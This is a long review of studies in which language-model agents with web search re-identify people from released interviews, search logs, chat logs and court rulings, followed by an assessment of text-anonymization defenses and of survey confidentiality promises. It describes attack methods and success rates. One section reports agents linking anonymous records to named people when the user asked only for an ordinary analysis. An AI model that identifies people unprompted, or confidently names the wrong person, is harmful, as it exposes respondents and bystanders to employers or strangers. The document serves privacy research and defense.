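The matching experiments all began with people whose identities the researchers knew, so they could check every answer. When an organization releases interviews or logs without names, outsiders who think they have identified someone can only judge how well that person fits the text. Three research teams have now tried to identify people in the same release, a set of interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025.

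### The Anthropic interviews

Anthropic built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, in which a language model conducts interviews on its own. In the first trial, it interviewed 1,250 professionals about using AI at work: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative jobs and 125 from science. Anthropic put the transcripts online with some details removed, including names and publication titles, but left in people's descriptions of their work.

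The interviews with scientists began with a request to describe a recent project, from the first idea to the final output. A research project is a strong quasi-identifier because few people work on any one narrow problem, and a finished project usually leads to a publication that names its authors.

The first published attack is in Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026). A model picked out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work, and an agent then searched the web for matching publications. The agent rated its confidence in each candidate on a five-point scale and gave reasons for and against. Seven interviews had a candidate with the top rating, and Li accepted six of these matches after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some of the six matches were to theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper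 with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents.

Follow-up questions made the attack easier. In several interviews, no single answer identified the project, but the details that the interviewing model drew out over many turns were enough together. A match also exposes the participant's other remarks. Some participants doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, and some described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might forbid.

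Lermen and colleagues gave their web-searching agent the profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The transcripts contradicted two of the names, leaving nine. Ko and colleagues used a different agent to try to identify the scientists from their interviews and confirmed six identities.

Two later attacks covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) kept 53 interviews for which the agent had found checkable evidence pointing to one person or to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) used a stricter count. The first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 interviews, but for 60 of these the agent had found the Anthropic dataset itself, and for three it had found a business. A second try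 on the 60 brought the number of interviews with a named person to 72. Wen and Li then ran the search up to four times for each, and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Forty-two matches passed, and they found one more by another route, for a total of 43.

### One release, several percentages

Each of these attacks yields very different percentages, depending on what one divides by.

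| Attack | Matches | Share of the interviews selected | Share of the 125 scientists | Share of all 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January 2026 | 6 | 25% of 24 | 4.8% | not attempted |
| Lermen and colleagues, February 2026 | 9 | 27% of 33 | 7.2% | not attempted |
| Li and colleagues, May 2026 | 53 | no selection | not reported | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li, October 2026 | 43 | 34% of 124 | not reported | 3.4% |

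The 34% in the last row is 42 matches out of the 124 interviews flagged in the first pass. Out of all the interviews, the attack succeeded on one in thirty.

The 25% is how often the search works once a scientist has talked about something published. It depends on the filter as well as the attack, since a looser filter would have let in more interviews with nothing to find. The middle column is more useful to a scientist deciding whether to give such an interview, and the risk there is roughly one in twenty to one in fourteen. The last column is closer to the risk for someone in another line of work. Wen and Li confirmed only three people from the 125 creative interviews and report a higher rate for scientists than for either of the other groups. An organization planning a release might care most about the count, because 43 people is a lot to expose even if they are a small share.

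These percentages don't measure recall, which would require knowing how many of the interviewees could be identified. That number can also change as interviewees publish their work. Li rejected the seventh match because the interviewee's main project was probably still under review, although the agent had already found earlier papers by a largely overlapping group of authors. Once the project is published, the same search of the same transcript may identify the interviewee.

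### Matches without an answer key

A person who checks a match by hand can catch contradictions, as Lermen and colleagues did twice, but a wrong match that fits the details is much harder to catch. For example, two doctoral students in one laboratory might use the same instrument on related problems and publish a year apart. An interview with one could match the other's thesis on method, timeline and team, and a careful reader might accept the match.

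Lermen and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their attack or of Li's. Even if they judged all 11 names correctly, the sample is so small that the true precision could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. The three teams also withheld the identities to protect the interviewees. This was the right choice, but it removed a useful check, because two teams independently reaching the same name would be good evidence that the name is correct. Ko and colleagues found as many people as Li did but cannot tell whether they are the same people.

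Repeating a search, as Wen and Li did, removes unstable guesses. Thirty of their 72 named candidates failed this test, so a single confident answer was unreliable. But a model can also make the same mistake every time, for example by always preferring the best-known researcher in a small field. Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 named the same author for a Reddit comment in all five runs, the name was right only 77% of the time. That test did not involve web search, so the rate may not apply to the 43 matches, but it is a reason not to treat them all as confirmed identifications.

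Anthropic could presumably settle the question, since it recruited the participants. Li sent the company some examples to verify but reports no confirmation or denial.

### Anthropic's response

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release. She suggested taking the dataset down, or at least hiding it temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description what participants had consented to. Li reports no further action up to January 8, 2026.

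A spokesperson similarly said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that the participants knew their answers would become public and that Anthropic had not attributed any answer to an individual. The spokesperson added that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" where research calls for anonymization.

If the consent was as Anthropic describes it, nobody broke a promise of anonymity. It is less clear what participants understood, because the company has not published the full consent process. The interviewer told people in the general workforce that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Read strictly, this means only that Anthropic will not attach names, and a stranger might still work them out. Many people would take it to mean that nobody could tell who they were. Anthropic's terms for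 interviews completed after March 23, 2026 allow it to publish responses in de-identified form, in line with choices that participants make during the session.

### A test with known answers

Wen and Li created AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so that they could check guessed identities against the true ones. They started from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and invite questions, and kept the people who had linked to a working web page about themselves. A language model listed facts from each person's page. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview in which that person answers eight questions about AI at work, modeled on those in the Anthropic interviews. The model had to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them. Two other models flagged errors and leaks, and the researchers reviewed the flagged interviews and redacted the remaining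 leaks. They have not released the interviews or the names.

To test how realistic the synthetic interviews were, 30 people each read ten transcripts, half of them real Anthropic interviews, and judged whether a human or a machine had given the answers. They were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They judged 70% of the synthetic answers and 69% of the real ones to be human.

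This shows that the synthetic interviews sound right, but not that they contain a realistic amount of identifying detail. About half of the facts from a person's page appear in the interview, stated or implied. Those facts all come from a web page, so there is always something for a search to find, whereas a real interviewee spends much of the time on things no web page mentions.

The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning level, with or without search. Most could make up to ten searches per interview, with the original Reddit forum blocked. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews, and two of those five used models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Among the five, more searching did not help much, and the slowest took six times as long as the fastest but scored about the same.

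Under this scoring, a model gets credit if any name it offers is correct, and models often offered several. For the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were correct, but 89% to 97% of those offered with high confidence were.

#### Memory and search

Without search, three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named 15% to 28% of the people. They relied only on what they had learned in training, which presumably included many of the Reddit posts that Wen and Li blocked from the search results. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, named 2.8%.

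Models also identified people from memory when they could search. Wen and Li checked whether a model searched for the person's name before or after the name had appeared in a result. If it searched for the name before, it was checking a name it had recalled. Kimi K3 recalled the name in 22% of all interviews and found it through search in 19%, and GLM-5.3 Flash was almost evenly split. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra found the name through search three to five times as often as they recalled it. Removing a person's pages from the web would therefore prevent only about half of the identifications by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

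When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, they were identified in 91% of cases. Finding them was harder. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting did best: its searches found the right person in 53% of interviews, and it named them in 48%. If that holds for real interviews, people whose work leaves little trace online are protected mainly because there is little to find, and much less because they are hard to recognize.

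The failures can hurt people who are wrongly named. When the right name was in the results but the model settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave 61% of its candidates with high confidence, up from 15% with search, while the precision of its most confident names fell from 99% to 55%.

#### Who the subjects are

Wen and Li acknowledge that the AgentDoxx rates do not apply to the general population. Every subject had volunteered to take questions in public and had a web page, and 350 of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers or company heads. Even within this group, models confidently named 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors, averaged over all the set-ups. A professor's institution, field and publications appear together in public indexes and usually point to one person, while an actor shares every credit with the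 rest of the cast.

Every subject also had a true match to find, so the high precision reflects the best case for an attacker. In the real interviews, where most people may have no findable match, 30 of 72 confident identifications did not hold up when the attack was repeated. A different model made those guesses, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the base-rate formula does predict lower precision when fewer people have a match. Wen and Li also used the same 822 interviews to test edited transcripts and privacy instructions, because the correct identities are known, unlike in the real interviews.

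### Search histories and chat logs

In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories for research, with numbers in place of names. Two decades later, Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent with web search could identify people from these histories. They left out histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a résumé, and chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent proposed identities, and the researchers were able to confirm 10 of the 40 by hand from public evidence.

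The result of ten out of 40 may not hold for typical histories, because the researchers had picked those 40 for being unusually revealing, and nobody has run the same attack on a random sample. As with the interviews, the researchers had no list of true names to check against. The result is better evidence that a release can become less safe with age, because the AOL records have not changed since 2006, while the agent could draw on professional directories, institutional pages and archived websites.

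Ko and colleagues also tried 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own group's collection. The agent named one person, and the researchers could confirm the match because they knew the group's members. The share of people identified may be higher than one in 30, because the group had at most 12 possible users and one user may have written several of the conversations.

### Identification as a by-product

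In all these attacks the researchers set out to find people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people when the user wants something else. Their test, InferLink, uses the pairs of invented ten-row tables described earlier, one anonymous and one of known individuals, with exactly one person in both. The tables stay the same across three versions of the test, and only the request changes. The user asks whether customers who write product reviews also spend more, asks for anyone who appears in both tables, or specifies a person and asks for their anonymous record. The results table shows how often each model linked the right records, out of 60 tasks per cell.

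| Request | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 77% | 13% | 40% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 92% | 85% | 48% |
| Find a specified person | 98% | 85% | 72% |

Each cell has 60 tasks, 20 for each of three kinds of clue. Under the ordinary request, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 tasks for two kinds of clue and 14 of 20 for the third. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

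Even if the analysis calls for both tables, whether an agent linked the person depended largely on the model, not on the requirements of the task. GPT-5 completed the ordinary analyses nearly as well as Claude 4.5, with an average score of 0.87 against 0.97, but linked the person far less often. The tables were tiny, though, and always contained a match. An agent might not find one as readily in a real dataset with thousands of rows.

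Unrequested identification matters because the usual precautions are aimed at people who intend to identify someone. Suppose the tram commuter's employer wants to know whether staff who dislike the early shift take more sick leave. An analyst uploads the survey comments and the sick-leave records and asks for a summary. An agent that tries to answer person by person will match comments to employees, and the analyst may open the file and see who complained. The analyst may have signed an agreement never to identify respondents. The ICO's guidance describes a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify a person, so a risk assessment built around that figure can overlook the analyst.

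An attacker can also identify someone without asking for a name. In a second version of their attack on the Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li asked only which public works fitted the interview. This was enough to find 27 of the 43 matches.

### Court rulings

Courts in several European countries remove people's names from rulings before publishing them, and attempts to re-identify those people have mostly failed. The main study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), is now dated. It tested language models on 7,673 rulings that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court made in 2019, and the models identified one person. The court, which knows the real names, agreed to check the plausible guesses, whereas the interview attacks lack this kind of confirmation.

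Several features of the test kept that number low. The models could not search the web, and the two that identified the person were small models trained on Swiss news and rulings. GPT-4, the strongest model, was tested only on the 50 rulings for which the other models had produced the most plausible guesses. It replied each time that the text did not contain the person's name, possibly because its training discouraged guessing people's identities.

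The researchers also tested GPT-4 on seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by painstakingly comparing the text with newspaper articles. For each case, they collected about a hundred related articles and mixed in a thousand unrelated ones. A search program picked out the most relevant passages, and GPT-4 used these to identify five of the seven people, though it gave a full name for only one. So GPT-4 could already connect a ruling to the right articles when someone had gathered them. Agents with web search have since become able to find the articles themselves. Nyffenegger and colleagues warned that such tools would raise the risk of identification, and urged courts to repeat tests like theirs regularly.

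Nobody seems to have rerun the Swiss test with a current agent. The nearest later work, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), tests attacks on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It measures how much of the masked text a model can restore from background documents, not how many people the model can name. A rerun would very likely find more than one person, because some defendants in the Swiss rulings were in the news. The number depends on how often the press reported enough to tell them apart.

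Experiments with human attackers in Germany suggest that little can be identified in most ordinary court cases. In Evert's *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (2025), six people spent up to 35 minutes on each of ten district court rulings, chosen for their many quasi-identifiers. They identified an insurance company and a city, but no individual. They also produced many false matches, including one based on a press report of a similar accident whose date differed by exactly a month. In a second test, on 17 more prominent cases that annotators had carefully rewritten with invented details, attackers still succeeded on a few, mostly because newspapers had covered them.

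## Whether editing the text protects the writer

Annotators rewrote the German court rulings by hand, which few organizations can afford to do for thousands of survey comments. Software can edit text before release for very little money, and researchers have tested several kinds of editing against attacks like those in the previous sections. Editing nearly always reduces the number of writers a model can identify. How much it helps depends on whether it removes or alters the clues the attacker uses, and many of those clues are part of what the writer meant to say.

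### What each method changes

The most common method is masking. A program looks for the names of people, places and organizations, and for items such as phone numbers, and replaces each with a label such as "[PERSON]". Masking would change almost nothing in the tram commuter's comment, which points to Manchester without naming any place.

Paraphrasing with a language model changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. "Ginnel" might become "alley", but a faithful paraphrase still mentions the yellow tram and the daughter in Year 11, because they are part of what the commuter said.

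An editor can also replace true details with false ones of the same kind, such as changing a yellow tram to a blue bus. The comment still reads naturally, and the attacker looks for the wrong person.

Editors can also learn from earlier attacks which words could identify a writer. Wen and Li gave a language model the records of attacks on their synthetic interviews, including each attacker's searches and their results, and had it mark the passages that led to the person being identified. They then trained a much smaller model to mark such passages from the interview alone, and deleted whatever it marked.

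The most elaborate method rewrites the text against a simulated attacker. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues paired two models. One reads the text and tries to infer the writer's age, city and other attributes. The other receives those guesses and rewrites the passages behind them. The first model then attacks the new version without seeing the old one, and the loop continues until it can infer nothing or reaches a set number of rounds. After a few rounds, the commuter's comment might read:

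> The early shift doesn't suit me. I have to leave before my child is up, and breakfast was the only time we talked.

The complaint survives, and the city, the school year and the older sibling are gone.

On real Reddit profiles, this feedback reduced the accuracy of attribute inference from 66.3% to 45.3% after three rounds. Accuracy cannot fall to zero, since an attacker who learns nothing will still guess a writer's sex correctly about half the time. Fairly small models that an organization can run on its own computers did better than a commercial masking service from Microsoft. Staab and colleagues measured whether a model could still infer facts about the writers. They did not test whether it could identify them, and they did not study writing style.

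### Editing the synthetic interviews

Wen and Li tested all the methods above except the simulated attacker on 143 of their synthetic interviews, using twelve model set-ups. They chose the 143 from interviews that at least one set-up had already identified, so the starting rate of 75.1% is far above the 48% that the best models reach on the full set. The table shows the share of the 143 people whom the models named correctly. Kimi K3 was the strongest attacker against masked text, and GPT-4.1 Mini without web search was the weakest.

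| Editing | Characters changed | Average of 12 set-ups | Kimi K3 | GPT-4.1 Mini, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% | 11.2% |
| Masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% | 5.6% |
| Marked passages reworded | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 4.9% |
| Marked passages deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% | 5.6% |

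The averages overstate how well the defenses work, because an attacker can use the best model. Wen and Li report that for 85.3% of the interviews, at least one set-up still named the right person after masking. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so either the other eleven set-ups identified nobody whom Kimi K3 missed, or the combined figure should be higher.

The choice of interviews may also exaggerate the benefit of editing. Models often give a different answer on a second try, and Wen and Li picked interviews on which a model had succeeded. If the 75.1% comes from those same runs, the model would probably have failed on some of the interviews on a second try even without editing.

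Masking had little effect because the researchers had already removed people's names. Only ordinary wording remained, such as a job description next to a project and the years it lasted. Deleting the marked passages removed about six times as much text as masking did and lowered the average by 40 points, compared with 13 for masking. The small model found only about half the text the larger model had marked, so better training might improve the result.

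False details halved the average while changing fewer than one character in a hundred, and they defeated all twelve set-ups on 44 of the 143 interviews. They sometimes failed because the editing missed a passage that repeated the true detail. Several of the models also noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate whom everything else supported. Wen and Li warn that even when this defense works, it can shift the harm to another real person whom the false details happen to fit.

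### Rewriting against an attacker who can search

Li and colleagues tested the simulated attacker on the 53 real Anthropic interviews that their agent had already traced, so these texts too were known to be vulnerable.

Staab and colleagues' method looks for eight attributes, such as age and occupation, but a scientist may be easy to identify from something else, such as an unusual instrument. Li and colleagues' system, AURA, therefore first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the specific interviewee. It then blanks out the passages that reveal them, writes several candidate replacements, and keeps the version that reveals the least. It uses the text's usefulness only to break ties.

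To measure how much useful information the editing removed, the researchers paired each fact about an interviewee's background with each point an analyst might take from the interview. They had a language model check how many of the 4,758 pairs it could still recover from the edited text. The table shows the results against GPT-5.4-mini, the most successful of their three attackers.

| Editing | People still named, of 53 | Pairs kept |
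|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Simulated attacker, eight attributes (Staab and colleagues) | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes | 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list made for each interview | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strong setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, weak setting | 10 | 59.3% |

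Asking a chatbot once to anonymize an interview, as most people would do first, left between a third and two-thirds of these interviewees identifiable. The detailed instructions did worse than the short ones, probably because they also listed what to preserve and the model kept identifying clues along with that material.

Making a list for each interview helped more than any other change. Seven people out of 53 is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 25%. But AURA with these lists also did better than the older anonymizer against the other two attackers, with 2 people identified instead of 11 and 2 instead of 10. None of the three attackers is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Li and colleagues warn that a stronger model may find clues theirs missed.

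The last two rows show an attempt to apply differential privacy to prose. The program replaces each word with one drawn at random from a language model's suggestions. Its guarantee covers one word at a time, and privacy losses add up. For a 1,000-word interview at ε = 10 per word, the total loss could reach 10,000, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for the text as a whole. The program still hid everyone at that setting, because it destroyed the interviews.

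Rewriting may also protect only the person it is aimed at. Oh and colleagues applied Staab and colleagues' method to European court rulings to protect the applicant in each case. With five of the six models they tried, the other people in the rulings received less protection, by up to 11 percentage points. In the same rulings, a masking program hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but an attacking model could still infer two-thirds of the personal facts.

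### Disguising the style

These tests all concern clues in the content. Desai and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing stops models from naming authors from memory. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the style harder to recognize without changing the content. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors.

Paraphrasing protected writers most on the private peer reviews by six researchers, where both models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Accuracy barely changed on papers and stories, falling from 34.7% to 31.4% for Opus 5.5 on papers and from 18.6% to 15.8% for Argon on stories. Of the 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 said it knew very well, it correctly attributed 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

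Content explains most of this pattern. A paraphrase that preserves a research paper's meaning also preserves its authors' methods and datasets, and a paraphrased story keeps its author's settings and preoccupations. A review mostly discusses someone else's work, so more of the evidence about who wrote it is probably in the wording. However, the drop on reviews does not measure style alone, because a model that rewords a review may also remove a remark that helps identify the reviewer.

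Paraphrasing would therefore help a well-known blogger who leaves a general opinion in a survey more than it would help the commuter, who can be found without anyone recognizing her prose. Claude Fable 5.2, which was better than either attacker at naming who wrote the unedited texts, might also recognize more authors from paraphrased texts.

### Two verdicts on medical text

Hospitals have masked patient records for longer than most organizations have released interviews, and two recent studies of medical text reach nearly opposite conclusions.

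Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested redaction on patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions. Their attacker knows three facts about one patient, worded differently from the record, and looks for the record that fits best. The attacker picked the right record 92% of the time when the records were unedited, and 79% of the time after Microsoft's commercial redaction service had processed them. Xin and colleagues estimated that the attacker could learn 85% of the original information from the chosen record before redaction and 74% after.

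The 74% is less alarming than it sounds, because redaction is supposed to leave symptoms and test results in place. Most of the remaining information is what a hospital would want to release. The 79% is a better measure of the risk, but it assumes an attacker who already knows three facts about the patient and knows that the patient is in the data. A relative or colleague might know all this, but a stranger rarely would. Rewriting the text against a simulated attacker lowered the rate to 54%.

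*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from combining many detectors. Its recommended system runs thirteen programs on each document and replaces a word if any of them flags it as identifying. If three detectors each missed one name in ten, independently of one another, together they would miss one in a thousand. Real detectors tend to miss the same unusual names, so the gain is smaller, but the thirteen together missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person in 400 German discharge letters from heart patients. The system replaces each name with an invented one that stays the same across the collection, so a researcher can still follow a patient.

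The researchers then tried to decode the invented names by comparing how often each appeared with how common real names are, but identified nobody. On 58,636 e-mails from the energy company Enron, they compared the words surrounding each name to find the same person elsewhere in the collection. This attack ranked the right person first in 72% of cases on the original e-mails. After the names were replaced, it did so in 0.9% of cases, or 3.9% when the attacker could train on labeled examples. When the system replaced a name only if two detectors agreed, the number of real names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the success rate of the attack without labeled examples rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. Maier (2026), in a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that masking clinical text "has become very safe" with enough detectors, and advises hospitals to focus on finding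 every name.

### Why the results differ

Wen and Li's strongest models used web search, but none of Maier and colleagues' attacks did. On the same masked interviews, Kimi K3 with search identified 85.3% of the people, while GPT-4.1 Mini without search identified 5.6%. A hospital that tested its masking only against the weaker model would conclude that the interviews were nearly safe.

In the test by Maier and colleagues that most resembles the attacks on interviews, a language model, gpt-oss-120B, had to pick a masked person's name from a list of ten. On published court rulings, it was right 99.5% of the time before masking, 11% when invented names replaced the real ones, and 34% when blanks did. A random guess would be right 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model remembered some of the rulings, and that false names misled it while blanks did not. An attacker can replace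 every invented name with a blank, so 34% is the safer estimate for both methods.

The people named in the texts also differ. Someone had already removed the real names from the discharge letters, and the researchers inserted invented ones to have something to detect, so identifying a real patient could not have counted as a correct answer. Even before any masking, comparing surrounding words succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the letters, because discharge letters contain much the same information about everyone. The researchers write that the near-zero figures "describe the corpus more than the protection". The e-mail result does not have this problem and is better evidence that the method works.

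For real letters, the amount of public information about the patient probably matters most. A drug dose or a heart measurement matches nothing on the kind of professional web page that exposed Wen and Li's subjects, so even an excellent search agent would usually have nothing to find, as the human attackers discovered with ordinary German court cases. The exceptions are patients whose illness was in the newspapers and patients whom the attacker knows. Maier and colleagues left the dates in the letters, so a coworker who remembers which week someone was in hospital could use them to identify that person.

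Running a search agent on masked letters whose real patients the hospital knows would show how much protection comes from masking and how much from patients' obscurity. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or a test of the thirteen detectors on interviews. The combined detectors might do better on interviews than the single program Wen and Li used, but partly by accident, because using so many also removes a lot of harmless text.

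### What the data lose

The thirteen detectors altered about 13% of the ordinary words in the discharge letters and 38% of those in the e-mails. Masking does little harm to some uses of the text, such as extracting medications from the letters, where a program scored 0.371 out of 1 on the originals and 0.346 after masking with all fifteen detectors in the study. The loss was much larger when Xin and colleagues generated artificial patient records with differential privacy and had a model answer the exam questions from them. The model got 42% right, compared with 69% from the real descriptions and 44% with no description.

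Editing interviews and open survey answers can hide who holds a view, which analysts want to know as well as the view itself. An employer who reads the rewritten version of the commuter's comment learns that the early shift separates parents from their children, but not that the problem is greater for people who depend on the first tram. Deleting a detail leaves a visible gap, but if an editor inserts false details, an analyst who counts how many respondents travel by bus will get a wrong number and have no way of noticing.

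Researchers can keep some control over these losses by checking the edits themselves. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, ran two small models offline on an ordinary computer, so that interview transcripts never went to an AI company. The better model found over 91% of the sensitive items in a sample of transcripts, more than a human reviewer did, but it also flagged harmless passages more often. The sentiment stayed the same in 94.8% of cases, but sentiment is a loose test of meaning, since the commuter's comment would be just as negative without the tram.

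Respondents can also edit their own answers with a chatbot, and many people already polish their writing this way. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific texts written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning stayed close to the original, but the texts became more alike. The variance in writing complexity, a measure of how much writers differ in the difficulty of their prose, fell by 21% to 50% across the datasets and models.

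The same variance also fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This evidence is weaker because other things changed at the same time, and the decline in the abstracts had begun before the release. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) similarly reports that traces of a writer's native language in English scientific papers faded most when neural machine translation arrived around 2016, and that the further change after chatbots appeared was not statistically significant.

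More uniform prose gives writers a little protection and takes information away from researchers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the work by Sourati and colleagues, warns that clues to identity, personality and mental health may become harder to read from people's language. Desai and colleagues' tests on journal reviews suggest that the protection can be strong, since Fable 5.2 hardly ever named the reviewer when a detector had labeled the review as AI-generated. But in many of those reviews, the AI may have supplied the opinions as well as the wording. If survey respondents relied on chatbots to that extent, they would be harder to identify, but the survey would partly measure the chatbot's views.

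## What surveys can promise

Editing protects people after they have answered, but they decide what to write based on what the invitation told them. Most invitations describe the answers as anonymous, confidential, or "reported only in aggregate". These are different promises, and language models make each one harder to keep in a different way.

### What the phrases mean

A promise of anonymity fails as soon as a colleague or a stranger can work out who wrote an answer, however careful the collector was. An organization can keep a promise of confidentiality even if a model could name every respondent, as long as the organization protects the answers and doesn't try to identify who wrote them. AI agents make that promise easier to break by accident, for example when an analyst uploads comments and staff records together.

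A promise to report answers "only in aggregate" limits what appears in the results but doesn't restrict who can read the raw answers. Aggregate results can also reveal an individual's answer. Suppose a firm never reports on fewer than ten people. One page of its report gives a department of 12 an average satisfaction of 7.00 out of 10, and another gives the department's 11 day-shift workers an average of 7.45. The scores add up to 84 and 82, so the one person on the night shift must have answered 2. Lin and Slavković cite research from 2003 showing that aggregate results could let someone reconstruct sensitive information, and warn that the risk builds up as organizations release more results from the same data. Many reports described as aggregate also quote comments word for word.

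### The outsider, the survey firm and the employer

How much a promise is worth depends on who might want to break it and what that person already holds.

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The published file and the web | Members of small groups, and people whose comments match something public |
| Survey firm | The answers, often with e-mail addresses or panel records | Everyone, if the firm breaks its word or loses the data |
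| Employer | The comments, the staff directory, staff e-mails and personal knowledge | Potentially anyone who writes a comment |

An outsider can rarely identify anyone from multiple-choice answers in a national survey, because thousands of other adults usually share a respondent's answers. Comments and interviews can make some people identifiable, as they did for scientists in the Anthropic interviews. A survey cannot reliably promise anonymity to people who have published a lot if it releases their words unedited. Deleting old posts would not help them much because, as Desai and colleagues point out, it cannot remove what a model has already learned about the writer.

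A survey firm often needs no language model to identify respondents, because it sent each person an individual link. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, quotes a columnist who lost trust in a staff survey's confidentiality after she got an e-mail reminder that she hadn't completed it. The reminder proves only that the system records who has answered. The system may store that record separately from the answers, but respondents cannot check, so the right word for such a survey is "confidential", not "anonymous".

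If the firm sends the comments to an AI company for summarizing or uses that company's model as an interviewer, the AI company also handles respondents' answers. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), advise researchers to consider telling respondents when an outside AI platform may keep their personal data or train on it. They consider this especially important with consumer versions of the software.

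The employer can identify respondents most easily, because its candidate list is the staff directory and nearly everyone on it took the survey. It doesn't need a model that has memorized information about anyone, because its e-mail archive may hold hundreds of writing samples for each person, compared with the average of 20 that the 2012 authorship program used.

The topic of a comment also helps identify its writer more in a workplace than in a research field. Gloire and Mitra had models rate how likely each of five candidates was to have written an abstract. When the other four came from unrelated fields, the true author stayed above the cutoff 84.1% of the time. That only narrows the list, but a company's staff also work in unrelated jobs, and a complaint about invoicing software probably didn't come from warehouse staff.

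Some employers already keep survey comments and staff messages in one system. The staffing firm Robert Half describes "employee listening" software that analyzes survey answers, internal messages, e-mail and comments on performance reviews. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) reports on tools that detect a falling mood in a team's messages. The stated purpose of these tools is to measure morale, and neither account suggests that employers use them to identify people. But a manager with access to such a system would only have to ask it who wrote a comment.

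Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack that matches real survey comments to the same people's e-mails. A 40-word comment gives a model little evidence of style, and people may write differently in a survey than to a client. Both limits would reduce the number of correct identifications, but they wouldn't stop a manager from acting on a guess.

### One sentence of free text

Careful survey designers have long known how to make demographic questions safer. The respondent in the invented profession of 5,000 was probably the only member with her five answers. A better questionnaire would drop subfield, ask for region instead of country, and use ten-year age bands. Suppose her region has 25% of the members, her gender 30%, her age band 30% and her range of years in the job 20%. The share of the profession that fits is

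0.25 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0045

or about 22 other people, compared with 0.18 before. Someone who picked one of the matching members at random would be right about 4% of the time.

This protection has two gaps. The average understates the risk to people with unusual answers. A woman in a region with 5% of the members and an age band with 4% would be expected to share all four answers with only 0.6 other members. The figure also assumes that the attacker doesn't know who took part. If 500 members responded and a colleague knows that a typical member was one of them, he needs to consider only the rows in the file, where about two others have the same answers. His chance of picking the right row is about 40%. A record of who responded is therefore sensitive even if it contains no answers.

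Now add an open question, and suppose she writes:

> I raised this when I sat on the standards committee, and nobody listened.

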